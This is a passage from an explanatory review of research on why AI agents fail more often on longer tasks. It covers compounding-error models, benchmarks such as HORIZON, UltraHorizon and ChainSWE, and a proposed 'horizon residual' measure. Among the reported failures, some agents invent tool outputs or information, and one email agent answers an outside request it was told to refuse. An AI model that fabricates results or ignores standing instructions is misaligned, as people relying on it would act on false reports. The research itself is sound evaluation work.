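If the formula holds, all four models would score above 99.8% on single additions, even though GPT-5 can handle lists 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models fail at long versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. They were replying to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, which reported that reasoning models collapse on sufficiently complex puzzles. Sinha and colleagues object that the models in that study followed the correct method for many steps before making a mistake, so they must have known the plan.

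The experiment shows that execution errors alone can make long tasks fail, but not that they cause most failures in real work, where the shop's agent also has to find the right files and decide what to change. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their results also count against the simplest form of compounding, because models that answered without reasoning became less accurate per turn as a run went on. An experiment with planted errors showed that this was partly because the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes.

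### A million steps without an error

If long tasks fail because of ordinary slips, catching the slips should make very long tasks possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle in one go usually succeed with up to five or six discs and almost never with many more. The test used 20 discs, which require 1,048,575 moves.

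The system made a fresh call to a model for every move and gave it only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. For the full puzzle, the system asked gpt-4.1-mini for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded overly long or badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong, and got every move right.

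The compounding formula shows why a small lead was enough. At one error in a thousand, a model without voting would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a three-vote lead, even if wrong answers always agree, the wrong move wins about one time in a billion, so the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%. Errors were independent enough for the method to work, though not completely, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

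Meyerson and colleagues changed the error rate and got the predicted result, which is stronger evidence than a curve that happens to fit. However, their method also removed the long history that an ordinary agent carries from step to step. They therefore showed that ordinary errors can account for failure on a long task when each step starts afresh, but left open whether a growing history causes more errors.

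Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that on arithmetic and other repetitive tasks, small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on most of the tasks they tried. Accuracy need not follow p^n exactly in this account, because a single small error may do no harm. Accumulated errors can still explain the failures without supposing that reasoning collapses.

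### What the formula assumes

The formula p^n assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from an error and that the task requires every step. Agents violate all of these assumptions to some extent, and some violations raise the success rate above p^n while others lower it.

The formula still works when steps vary in difficulty, provided that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard steps as short ones. If long tasks have a larger share of hard steps, success falls faster than the formula predicts. Success falls more slowly if errors occur mainly at a few critical steps whose number grows more slowly than the task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes this pattern for tokens. Suppose a 100-token answer has 10 critical tokens, a 400-token answer has 20, and the model gets 5% of critical tokens wrong and no others. Success then falls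 from 60% to 36%. If errors were equally likely at every token, it would fall to 13%.

Whole tasks can also differ in difficulty. If half the tasks in a benchmark carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry a 5% risk, the agent completes 75% of ten-step tasks. If all tasks carried the same risk, that figure would imply 6% success on hundred-step tasks, but the agent completes 19%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such mixing can make an agent's risk seem to fall during a task even when it is constant within each task. METR's tasks are mixed too, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. The risk per human minute also varies between tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI.

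Errors that cluster together raise success above p^n. In the extreme case, an agent with a 1% error rate per step might make all its errors in 1% of its attempts, and it would then complete 99% of tasks of any length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that Qwen3 30B completed 22% of long tasks, where compounding from its short-task score predicted 33%, and suggested that agents persist in an error once they have made it. But such clustering can't explain the shortfall if the first error already fails the task, because later errors can't lower success any further. To fall below the prediction, the agent must become more likely to make its first error as the task goes on, or long tasks must contain harder steps. On average, the ten models in that study did better than compounding predicts. They completed 76% of short tasks and 51% of tasks about four times as long, while raising the short-task average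 to the fourth power gives 34%.

Agents can complete longer tasks if they can recover from errors. If an agent immediately repairs nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate acts like a 0.1% rate, and the manageable length is ten times as long. Success still falls exponentially with length, but p is now the chance that a step leaves no lasting error. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to agents' better ability to adapt to mistakes. Success falls faster than compounding predicts if repairs get harder as a task goes on, and more slowly if a long task gives the agent more opportunities to notice old errors.

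*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents in three areas of work didn't notice their first error or recover from it on their own, and argues from this that the frequency of errors is not the main problem. But the simple formula assumes that an agent can't recover, and in that case the frequency of errors determines how far it gets. Some errors also make the next attempt harder. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a coding harness, in which GPT-4's file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Files that are hard to edit probably explain part of the gap, since they cause more of the failed edits.

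Finally, success declines more slowly if the agent can skip a step or get it wrong and still pass. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell steadily with length on every task that was not trivial for the model, and fell fastest on one where a single early mistake invalidated everything after it.

### What would refute the view

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It is useful because its predictions can be proved wrong. One test, the horizon residual, compares the success rate on the whole task with the rate predicted from its separate stages. If the stages are the same in both cases and the whole-task rate is reliably lower than predicted, something about doing them in sequence makes them harder. A reliably higher rate would also contradict the model, but would mean that long tasks are easier than it predicts.

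*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of software requests, found a higher success rate than p^n predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of stages when they were tested separately, which predicts a 35% success rate on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a chain's checker looks only at the final stage and the earlier results that later stages depend on. An agent can therefore make an error that would fail a separate stage and still pass the chain. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes some of the rest to genuine competence. The result rules out p^n for these agents under this scoring, but it doesn't support the idea that long tasks bring a new kind of failure.

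Stronger evidence against this view would be that agents do worse on the same early steps when the task is longer, since errors can't have added up before the agent has started. In *Beyond pass@1*, GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its attempts at short tasks before finishing the first subtask, but 25% of its attempts at very long ones. The first subtasks of the long tasks may have been harder. Zhao avoided this problem by giving Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from 2025, chains of arithmetic in which the first 24 steps were identical. It got all 24 right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there and in 72% when the chain continued to step 48. In a later experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt and little of it from asking for more steps.

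## The view that agents fail differently on long tasks

Agents that made only ordinary mistakes would still fail more often on longer tasks, but some researchers think that agents on long tasks also lose track of their plans and neglect their instructions in ways they seldom do on short ones. The main study behind this view is HORIZON, a benchmark Wang, Bai and colleagues released in April 2026. They lengthened tasks in four kinds of work, collected more than 3,100 trajectories, and had a language model sort the failures into seven categories.

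### How HORIZON lengthens a task

HORIZON measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. The researchers increase this number in steps called extension levels, using one of two methods.

Depth extension adds steps that every correct solution must include. In a short task, the agent might have to make a log file writable, while in the longer version it must first make the file read-only and check that this worked. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one request. In one web task, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. The parts don't depend on each other, but the agent has to switch between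 them and remember which ones it has finished.

The same level therefore means different things in different domains. A level-four web task combines four unrelated jobs, while a level-four operating-system task is a single job with extra sequential steps. The paper also formally defines the level as the number of nested sub-goals or branches, and by that definition a purely sequential task stays at level one however long it gets.

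The web tasks come from WebArena, a set of simulated shops, forums and other sites, and go up to level four, according to Wang, Bai and colleagues on the project's website. The operating-system tasks come from AgentBench, and the database tasks use MAC-SQL, a system that turns questions into database queries. Both sets of tasks go up to level eight. The robot tasks, which go up to level five, take place in a simulator with two robot arms and three coloured cubes.

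### Success in the four domains

The published curves cover GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models from 2025 that are well behind the best agents of late 2026. In every domain, success rates hold steady or fall slowly at first, then drop steeply. The drop comes after very few additions for web agents, while operating-system and database agents keep moderate success rates until later levels. After the drop, the two models score about equally badly in these three domains.

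On the robot tasks, success falls steeply with even a small extension:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Fourth length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

Compounding errors alone would lower GPT-5-mini's success rate from 93% to 41% only if the longer tasks were about twelve times as long as the shorter ones. The samples are small, though, since the percentages match 27 attempts at each length. More importantly, the model writes a complete plan from the positions of the cubes and never sees the result of any step, so it isn't working as an agent. In one failed attempt, the plan has an arm grasp a second cube while it is still holding the first. These results measure how well models plan without feedback, so they can't show how an agent copes with a long history of its own actions.

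### Seven kinds of failure

Wang, Bai and colleagues built their seven failure categories from earlier papers and from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product or process can go wrong. They expect three of the seven to occur mainly on long tasks.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Expected on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses or mishandles a change around it | A database's columns get new names, and the agent keeps using the old ones | Short and long tasks |
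| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | Told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl, a robot picks the bowl of the same colour | Short and long tasks |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | The agent takes "126 records found" to be the total number of customer reviews | Short and long tasks |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | Short and long tasks |
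| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an earlier constraint that it can still see | After filtering for new products, the agent puts a "Renewed" one in the cart | Mainly long tasks |
| History error accumulation | The agent keeps building on an earlier mistake | A table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later calculation uses it | Mainly long tasks |
| Memory limitation | Information drops out of the context window or a summary | While scrolling through a list of contributors, the agent loses the figures it saw at the top | Mainly long tasks |

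"Catastrophic forgetting" here mostly means that the agent ignores something still in its context window. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means that a model loses old skills when it trains on new ones.

The researchers used a language model to judge failed attempts. The judge reads the full record of an attempt, picks one primary category, gives the step at which the failure first occurred, and explains its choice in a sentence or two. To test the categories, two experts separately labelled the same 40 failures. Their agreement was 0.61 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The judge's agreement with one human annotator, also on 40 failures, was 0.84. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of the failures, these values would mean that the two experts gave the same label to 77% of them,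 and the judge and the annotator to 90%.

The judge thus agreed with one person more than the two experts agreed with each other. It may have learned that person's boundaries between categories, which another expert would draw differently. Forty failures are also too few to test the judge on the rarer categories. If memory limitation causes about one failure in nine, a random sample of 40 would contain only four or five examples of it on average.

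### The argument for a shift

Wang, Bai and colleagues describe failure on long tasks as "a structural shift in failure composition", with planning and memory errors becoming dominant. As a task gets longer, the number of ways to divide it into sub-plans multiplies, which makes a good overall plan harder to find. Agents often make planning errors early. Later actions build on the bad plan, and a mistake the agent could have repaired at the time becomes too hard to undo.

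Memory becomes a problem because the agent has to remember old constraints while it takes in new observations, with a limited context window and limited attention. The researchers describe an email agent instructed never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine correspondence, it answers a politely worded outside request, although the instruction is still in its context window. They conclude from all this that agents need better planning, checks during execution and better memory, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to be enough.

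Other studies support the point about early errors. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, agents kept and reused a mistaken belief or plan. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop tried a different action without questioning the belief behind the problem, and ended up in a new loop. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite results from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which agents make simple decisions over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had runs that derailed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or repeated itself.

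These findings are consistent with both views, however, because the compounding formula also assumes that the agent never repairs an early error. To show that long tasks are different, a study would have to find that early errors are more common in them, or harder to repair, than in short tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not vary task length, so they could not make this comparison.

### What HORIZON's failure counts show

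The direct test of a shift would be to count each kind of failure at every task length and compare the shares. HORIZON's appendices break failures down by domain and by model, but not by length. The paper's main chart of failures shows shares within each domain and overall totals of 72.5% for process-level failures (environment, instructions, planning or accumulated errors) and 27.5% for design-level ones (memory limitations, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions). These totals can't show whether planning errors, for example, make up a larger share of failures on long tasks than on short ones.

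| Domain | Failed attempts | Planning errors | Other common categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 75% | Environment 11%, memory limitation 6% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 37% | Instruction 26%, environment 17%, memory limitation 15% |
| Database | 53 | 79% | False assumption 8% |
| Robot | 78 | 95% | None above 5% |

Planning errors are the largest category in every domain and therefore overall. Memory limitation accounts for only about 11% of all failures, and even in the operating-system tasks it is less common than misread instructions or problems with the environment. The judge almost never chose history error accumulation, the category closest to early errors spreading. It makes up 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one attempt, and none elsewhere. This may be because the judge has to pick one category and say where the failure began, so an early planning error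 that ruins everything after it counts as a planning error.

The published figures also conflict. Design-level failures make up 20.8% of the GPT model's failures and 6.6% of the Claude model's, which combine to about 15% of the total, not the published 27.5%. Combining the figures for the four domains puts planning errors at 51% of all failures, but combining those for the two models puts them at 57%. It is also unclear which models were tested. The appendix's text attributes the failures to GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but the caption of a chart with the same success rates names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

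The two models, whichever they were, failed in different ways. On operating-system tasks, 58% of the GPT model's failures were planning errors and 25% were memory limitations. The Claude model's failures on these tasks mostly involved the environment (44%) or the instructions (23%), and only 2% of its failures across all tasks were memory limitations. If long tasks make agents in general more prone to planning and memory failures, the Claude model should show the same pattern.

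A breakdown of failures by task length would have included few failures on short tasks. For the web and operating-system domains, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, which excluded most of the tasks it failed at their original length. On the robot tasks, the same model's success rates imply about two failures at the shortest length, compared with 25 at the fourth. With so few failures, researchers can't tell whether planning errors were already the main cause on short tasks.

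### Labels applied after the fact

The categories also overlap. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a single failed attempt can involve forgetting, a false assumption and accumulated errors at once, although their judge has to choose one. In one of their example trajectories, a web agent sees that its latest cancelled order cost $365.42, but instead of reporting the figure, it leaves to browse video games. It returns to the orders page and leaves again, until it runs out of steps. They label this "history error accumulation". In another example, an agent sees the same figure and leaves for the video games in much the same way, but they attribute its behaviour to a loss of working memory.

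Three of the operating-system examples end with an agent suddenly counting the files in a system folder called /etc, although the tasks were to count errors in log files, list file sizes and add up integers. Wang, Bai and colleagues say the agent's reasoning gradually drifted from the task in the log-file example. But an identical irrelevant command in three unrelated tasks suggests a shared cause, perhaps something in the prompts.

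Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with another set of labels. The 44 failed runs they labeled "incorrect verification" began with five different kinds of error. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had invented something. The rest began with garbled handoffs between agents, misread observations or defective instructions. The mix of such labels could stay the same while the underlying causes changed, or change while the causes stayed the same.

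Their data also show how easily other differences between systems could be mistaken for an effect of length. Runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents, had a median of 33 steps, and 7% of its failures began with an agent making up information. Runs of CaptainAgent teams had a median of nine steps, and 39% of their failures began that way. The systems also assign work differently, and CaptainAgent's manager sometimes gave its team the wrong task at the start.

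HORIZON's definitions may add to the difficulty. Nearly all of them include an explanation of why long tasks make that failure worse, and the judge can see how long each trajectory is. It may therefore be biased towards the "long-task" categories when it labels a long trajectory.

Longer attempts also give an agent more opportunities for each kind of failure. Suppose the shop's coding agent has been told to leave the payment code alone, and has a 1% chance of ignoring that instruction at each edit. It will ignore the instruction in 5% of five-edit attempts and 39% of fifty-edit attempts, even though the chance per edit stays the same. Some failures almost never happen on short tasks. For example, a five-step attempt rarely overflows the context window. The mix of failures may therefore change with length, but this doesn't mean that the agent plans worse or pays less attention as it goes on.

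### Stuck in early habits

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UltraHorizon* that long runs may also go wrong because agents get stuck in their own early habits. Their benchmark asks agents to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, the agent moves around a grid of letters and must work out how each letter affects its score. The letter A, for example, adds two points if the total number of steps so far is divisible by three and subtracts one otherwise. In another, the agent feeds in sequences of letters and must infer the five rules that transform them. The third is a genetics laboratory, where the agent crosses alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene instead of two.

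A standard run takes more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens on average, and the longest setting takes over 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The best model averaged 14.3 points out of 100, while 33 human participants averaged 26.5.

The researchers read the trajectories and identified eight types of error: agents repeated themselves, settled on a hypothesis too early, made incoherent plans, misused tools, lost track of information, changed several things at once in an experiment, let errors spread, or misunderstood the environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked which of these appeared in each trajectory. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue organisms with white ones for dozens of steps and writing nearly identical notes about the results.

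Luo and colleagues propose two causes. One is a lack of basic abilities, such as logical reasoning or planning, which would also cause failures on short tasks. The other is "in-context locking", in which an agent becomes fixed on its early assumptions and habits. Locking would be a form of trajectory-induced degradation, since the agent's own history would make its later steps worse. But the researchers assigned causes to the error types when they defined them, and they attribute only repetition to locking alone. The number of trajectories with a given error therefore doesn't show how often locking caused it.

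As evidence for locking, they measured how GLM-4.5's token entropy changed during a run. Token entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and low when it strongly favours one. Entropy fell as runs went on and rose slightly near the end, when the model wrote its final answer. An agent stuck on one approach would produce this pattern, but so might a successful agent, because its notes and tool calls follow a familiar format and it has fewer open questions. Comparing successful and failed runs would help separate the two explanations.

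In another, more direct test, the researchers waited until GLM-4.5's history approached the limit of its context window, then cleared everything except the system prompt and told the agent to reread its own notes. They report that the agent used extra steps more effectively this way than when it was left to carry on. The old history may have been hurting the agent's performance, although rereading the notes could have helped by itself.

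Luo and colleagues also tried to separate length from difficulty by varying the number of hidden rules in the grid. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five, and they concluded that the length of the task could be the main obstacle. The score is the share of the rules that the agent identified, however, and converting it back into a number of rules gives a different picture:

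| Hidden rules | Share identified | Average number identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 |

When the number of rules increased from two to five, the agent still identified the same number on average, while its tool calls rose from 70 to 88. The share of rules it identified fell because there were more rules in total. One explanation is that GLM-4.5 could find only one easy rule and the rest were too hard for it at any task length. Another is that it always ran out of useful ideas after the same amount of progress. Under either explanation, its reasoning need not get worse on longer tasks.

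Luo and colleagues also report that errors accumulate as agents take more steps. Their judge could apply all eight labels to the same trajectory, so longer trajectories would receive more labels even if the agents behaved the same way throughout. The experiment with hidden rules compares scores at different lengths, but not the kinds of error the agents made.

### Meltdowns and early endings

*Beyond pass@1*, a study from spring 2026, comes closer to the comparison that HORIZON lacks, because it counts two kinds of trouble separately for tasks of different lengths. Its 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing. They are sorted into four equal-sized groups by how long they take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) attempted every task three times with each of two harnesses,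 for 23,392 attempts in total. The strongest were DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The study did not test leading closed models.

The study measures reliability in four ways. The reliability decay curve plots how often an agent passes a task on all three tries at each task length. The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for completed subtasks. The variance amplification factor compares how much results vary on long and short tasks. The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's behaviour appears to break down.

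Between the shortest and longest tasks, partial scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. Scores therefore fall little when tasks take people longer but don't require many more actions from the agent, which fits the compounding view well.

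For the four models that did best on long tasks, the variance in results was about two and a half times as high on the two longer groups of tasks as on the two shorter ones. Their lower success rates on the longer tasks explain almost all of this increase. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% to 83%, which alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. The weakest models failed most long tasks every time, so their results varied less.

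A meltdown, as the study defines it, is a change from coherent work to incoherent behaviour such as looping, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool outputs. To detect one, the researchers look at which tools the agent used in its last five calls and compute the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the calls that went to each tool. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0 bits, and five calls to different tools give 2.32. The detector reports a meltdown when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

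With five calls, the entropy can pass this threshold only if the agent uses at least four different tools. A coding agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again reaches 1.92 bits, although it is working normally. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses the looping that the definition mentions. The researchers set the threshold automatically from 1,590 attempts at short tasks and left a planned comparison with human labels for later work.

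By this measure, meltdowns were most common in two of the strongest models. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 4% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 19% at the longest, and MiniMax M2.5 in 4% and 13%. DeepSeek V3's rate did not rise steadily, falling from 10% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes to 5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. No other model exceeded 4% at any length. The study's explanation is that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which they sometimes lose control of, while weaker models follow simple routines.

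However, stronger models may use more tools, and longer attempts give the detector more chances to wrongly flag a meltdown. DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown rate of 19% and failed only about 20% of the longest tasks, so either nearly all of its failures involved a meltdown or the detector also flagged attempts that succeeded.

The study also counted attempts that ended before the agent completed the first subtask, and this count is better evidence that the mix of failures changes. As GLM-4.5 Air's overall failure rate rose from 5% on the shortest tasks to 33% on the longest, the share of its failures that came this early rose from about a fifth to about three-quarters. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from just over a quarter to just over half. If agents had the same chance of an error at every step, the share of failures that occur after the first subtask should rise as tasks get longer.

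Besides harder first subtasks, a possible reason is the harness's limit of 120,000 input tokens per attempt. If the limit counted the history that the harness resends with every call, twenty calls averaging 6,000 tokens would use it up. An agent that had to read many files before changing anything could then run out of tokens before finishing the first subtask, even if it made no mistakes.

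## The view that success rates alone cannot decide

More of the long attempts in *Beyond pass@1* ended early, which could be due to harder opening subtasks, a token limit or a real change in how agents work. Peng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent argued in July 2026 that most evidence about long tasks is ambiguous in this way. If an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, people have reason not to rely on it for long tasks, but they still don't know why it fails. The researchers propose the horizon residual as a first step towards an explanation.

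### Three reasons for a falling curve

Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success might fall as tasks get longer and propose a different control for each. The table applies them to the shop's migration.

| Reason | In the shop's migration | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Each edit is as easy as before, but more edits have to go right | Measure success on each stage separately and multiply the results |
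| Harder steps | Longer migrations reach into older and worse-documented code | Compare long and short tasks whose stages are equally hard for the agent |
| Steps made harder by earlier execution | Old test logs distract the agent, or its own clumsy storage code gets in the way | Compare the agent's normal history with one that researchers have cleared, shortened or repaired |

"Harder" here means harder for a particular agent with particular tools. The same code change can be easy when a failing test points to the faulty line and difficult when the agent gets no feedback until the end. Researchers therefore have to measure how difficult a task is for the agent, which may differ from how difficult people rate it.

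Trajectory-induced degradation, in which an agent's earlier execution makes later steps harder, can come from the text in the context window or from the environment. Damage from the text is commonly called "context rot". Damage from the environment can remain after the conversation is cleared. For example, if the agent has written clumsy storage code, clearing the conversation does not remove it.

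Correlations within long runs can't settle whether failures rise gradually or change in kind as tasks get longer. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software projects, none of the 71 runs that used compaction succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. But the runs that used compaction may already have been going badly when it began.

### The horizon residual

To calculate the horizon residual, researchers start from a list of stages that a checker can verify. For each stage, they prepare a checkpoint, a saved state in which the earlier stages are already complete, and start the agent from it many times. Let qᵢ be the agent's success rate on stage i when it starts from that checkpoint. If the task requires every stage, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

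P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent, with the same harness and tools, then attempts the whole task from beginning to end, which gives an observed success rate. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

A residual of zero means the agent did as well on the whole task as its results on the separate stages predict. A positive residual means it did worse, and a negative one means it did better. In *APIFlow-Bench*, GPT-5.5 completed about twice as many chains as its results on the separate stages predicted, so the residual would be about −0.73.

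This prediction is more flexible than p^n because each stage can have its own success rate. It accounts for a longer task having more steps, some of which may be harder. Any remaining difference between predicted and observed success must come from doing the stages in sequence or from some mismatch between the two tests.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an agent that must make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An agent that completed the whole task 41% of the time would show no sign of a special long-task problem, even though it failed more often than not. If it completed the task only 10% of the time, the residual would be ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, meaning it succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted.

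The residual can also show at which stage the agent falls behind. Let rᵢ be the agent's success rate on stage i during full attempts, counting only attempts in which it passed all the earlier stages. The observed success rate is then r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Dividing the predicted rate by the observed rate gives

P(expected) / P(observed) = (q₁/r₁) × (q₂/r₂) × … × (qₙ/rₙ)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

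residual = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

Each stage contributes one term. In the four-repair example, the terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which correspond to these success rates:

| Repair | Success when attempted separately | Success during the full task | Contribution to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

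A careless edit during the first repair might do no harm until the agent reaches the third. Researchers would investigate the third repair first because it is affected most, but the cause may lie earlier.

Researchers have to calculate the predicted success rate for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds at the repairs in half the tasks and succeeds at 60% of them in the other half. Its predicted success rate on four repairs is 100% in the first half and 13% in the second, which averages to about 56%. Averaging first would give 80% per repair and a prediction of 41%, which is too low.

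### What the residual leaves open

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the residual depends on how someone divides the task. The shop's migration has four stages if each layer of the software counts as one, but another expert might divide the storage work in two or combine the interface with the web pages. Two reasonable divisions could give residuals with opposite signs. Peng and colleagues propose that researchers publish several divisions in advance and draw a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

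Checkpoints also give the agent information. An agent that starts at the third stage of the migration can read a correct version of the storage code, and the instructions may tell it which part to change next. On the full task it has to work these things out itself. The checkpoints therefore raise the predicted success rate, and if the agent falls short of that prediction on the full task, the cause may be the missing information rather than the long history.

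The separate stages may also not fit together. If the agent names its new database columns "first_name" and "last_name", its solution may be good but incompatible with a later checkpoint that uses "given_name" and "family_name". Tasks that allow retries or several routes to the goal need a more complicated prediction than a simple product. Budgets can also distort the comparison, since four separate attempts may together use more tokens and time than the agent gets for the whole task.

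The logarithm becomes unstable when success is rare. If the separate stages predict 1% success and the agent fails all 50 full attempts, the residual could be large or zero. Even the four-repair example needs many attempts. With 100 attempts at each repair and 100 at the whole task, the paper's approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.0 for the residual of 1.4. With 20 attempts at each, the interval runs from just above zero to 2.8.

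The residual's main limitation is that it doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch. Old logs, damaged code, a forgotten goal and a missing hint could all produce the same residual. To find out which is responsible, researchers have to change one of them and see whether the residual shrinks. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carries out their whole procedure, but several software benchmarks include part of the comparison.

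### Bugs fixed in sequence

The closest study is *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), which arranges real bugs from 54 Python projects in chains, nearly all of length three. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping parts of the code. Seven models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted each bug under three conditions. In the first, the researchers installed the project's own fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started. In the second, the agent worked on code that contained its own earlier fixes, but began a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it kept both its earlier code and the earlier conversation.

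On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier fixes were correct and 36.5% when they inherited their own edits. Keeping the conversation hardly changed the average, at 36.9%, though GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. For most of these models, the lower fix rate therefore came from the code they inherited rather than from the conversation.

Jin and colleagues can also rule out harder bugs as the explanation. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 61% on first bugs to 76% on third bugs when the project contained correct earlier fixes, but fell from 63% to 28% when it contained the model's own earlier fixes. The bugs, model, tools and prompts were the same in both conditions, and only the state of the project differed.

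When the researchers could trace a later failure to a single file, the cause was an earlier fix that left out necessary changes about nine times as often as one that made unnecessary changes. In one chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the project's own fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. The agent edited the right file correctly for a later bug, but a test failed because it relied on the missing changes. In another chain, the agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

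Some of these omissions may not be the agent's fault. The project's fix can include improvements missing from the bug report, and Jin and colleagues admit that an agent sometimes couldn't have inferred them. In those cases, installing the fix gives the agent more than a correct answer to the earlier request. The researchers also selected chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half the bugs from a correct starting point. This excluded chains that were too hard, but favoured bugs that are easier to solve from a correct starting point.

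The study counts 318 of 663 later failures (48%) as "chain errors", because the same model solved the bug when the earlier fixes were correct. This figure probably overstates the damage, since an agent with a 50% chance of fixing a bug will fail a first attempt and pass a second a quarter of the time, even if the code is the same. The fall in the average from 58.9% to 36.5% is better evidence, because chance should affect both conditions equally.

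### Separate and continuous milestones

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger pieces of work in *SWE-Milestone*. They divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development changing 27 files on average. In the separate condition, the agent began each milestone from a correct copy of the project. In the continuous condition, it kept building on its own code and received new milestones as it completed the ones they depended on.

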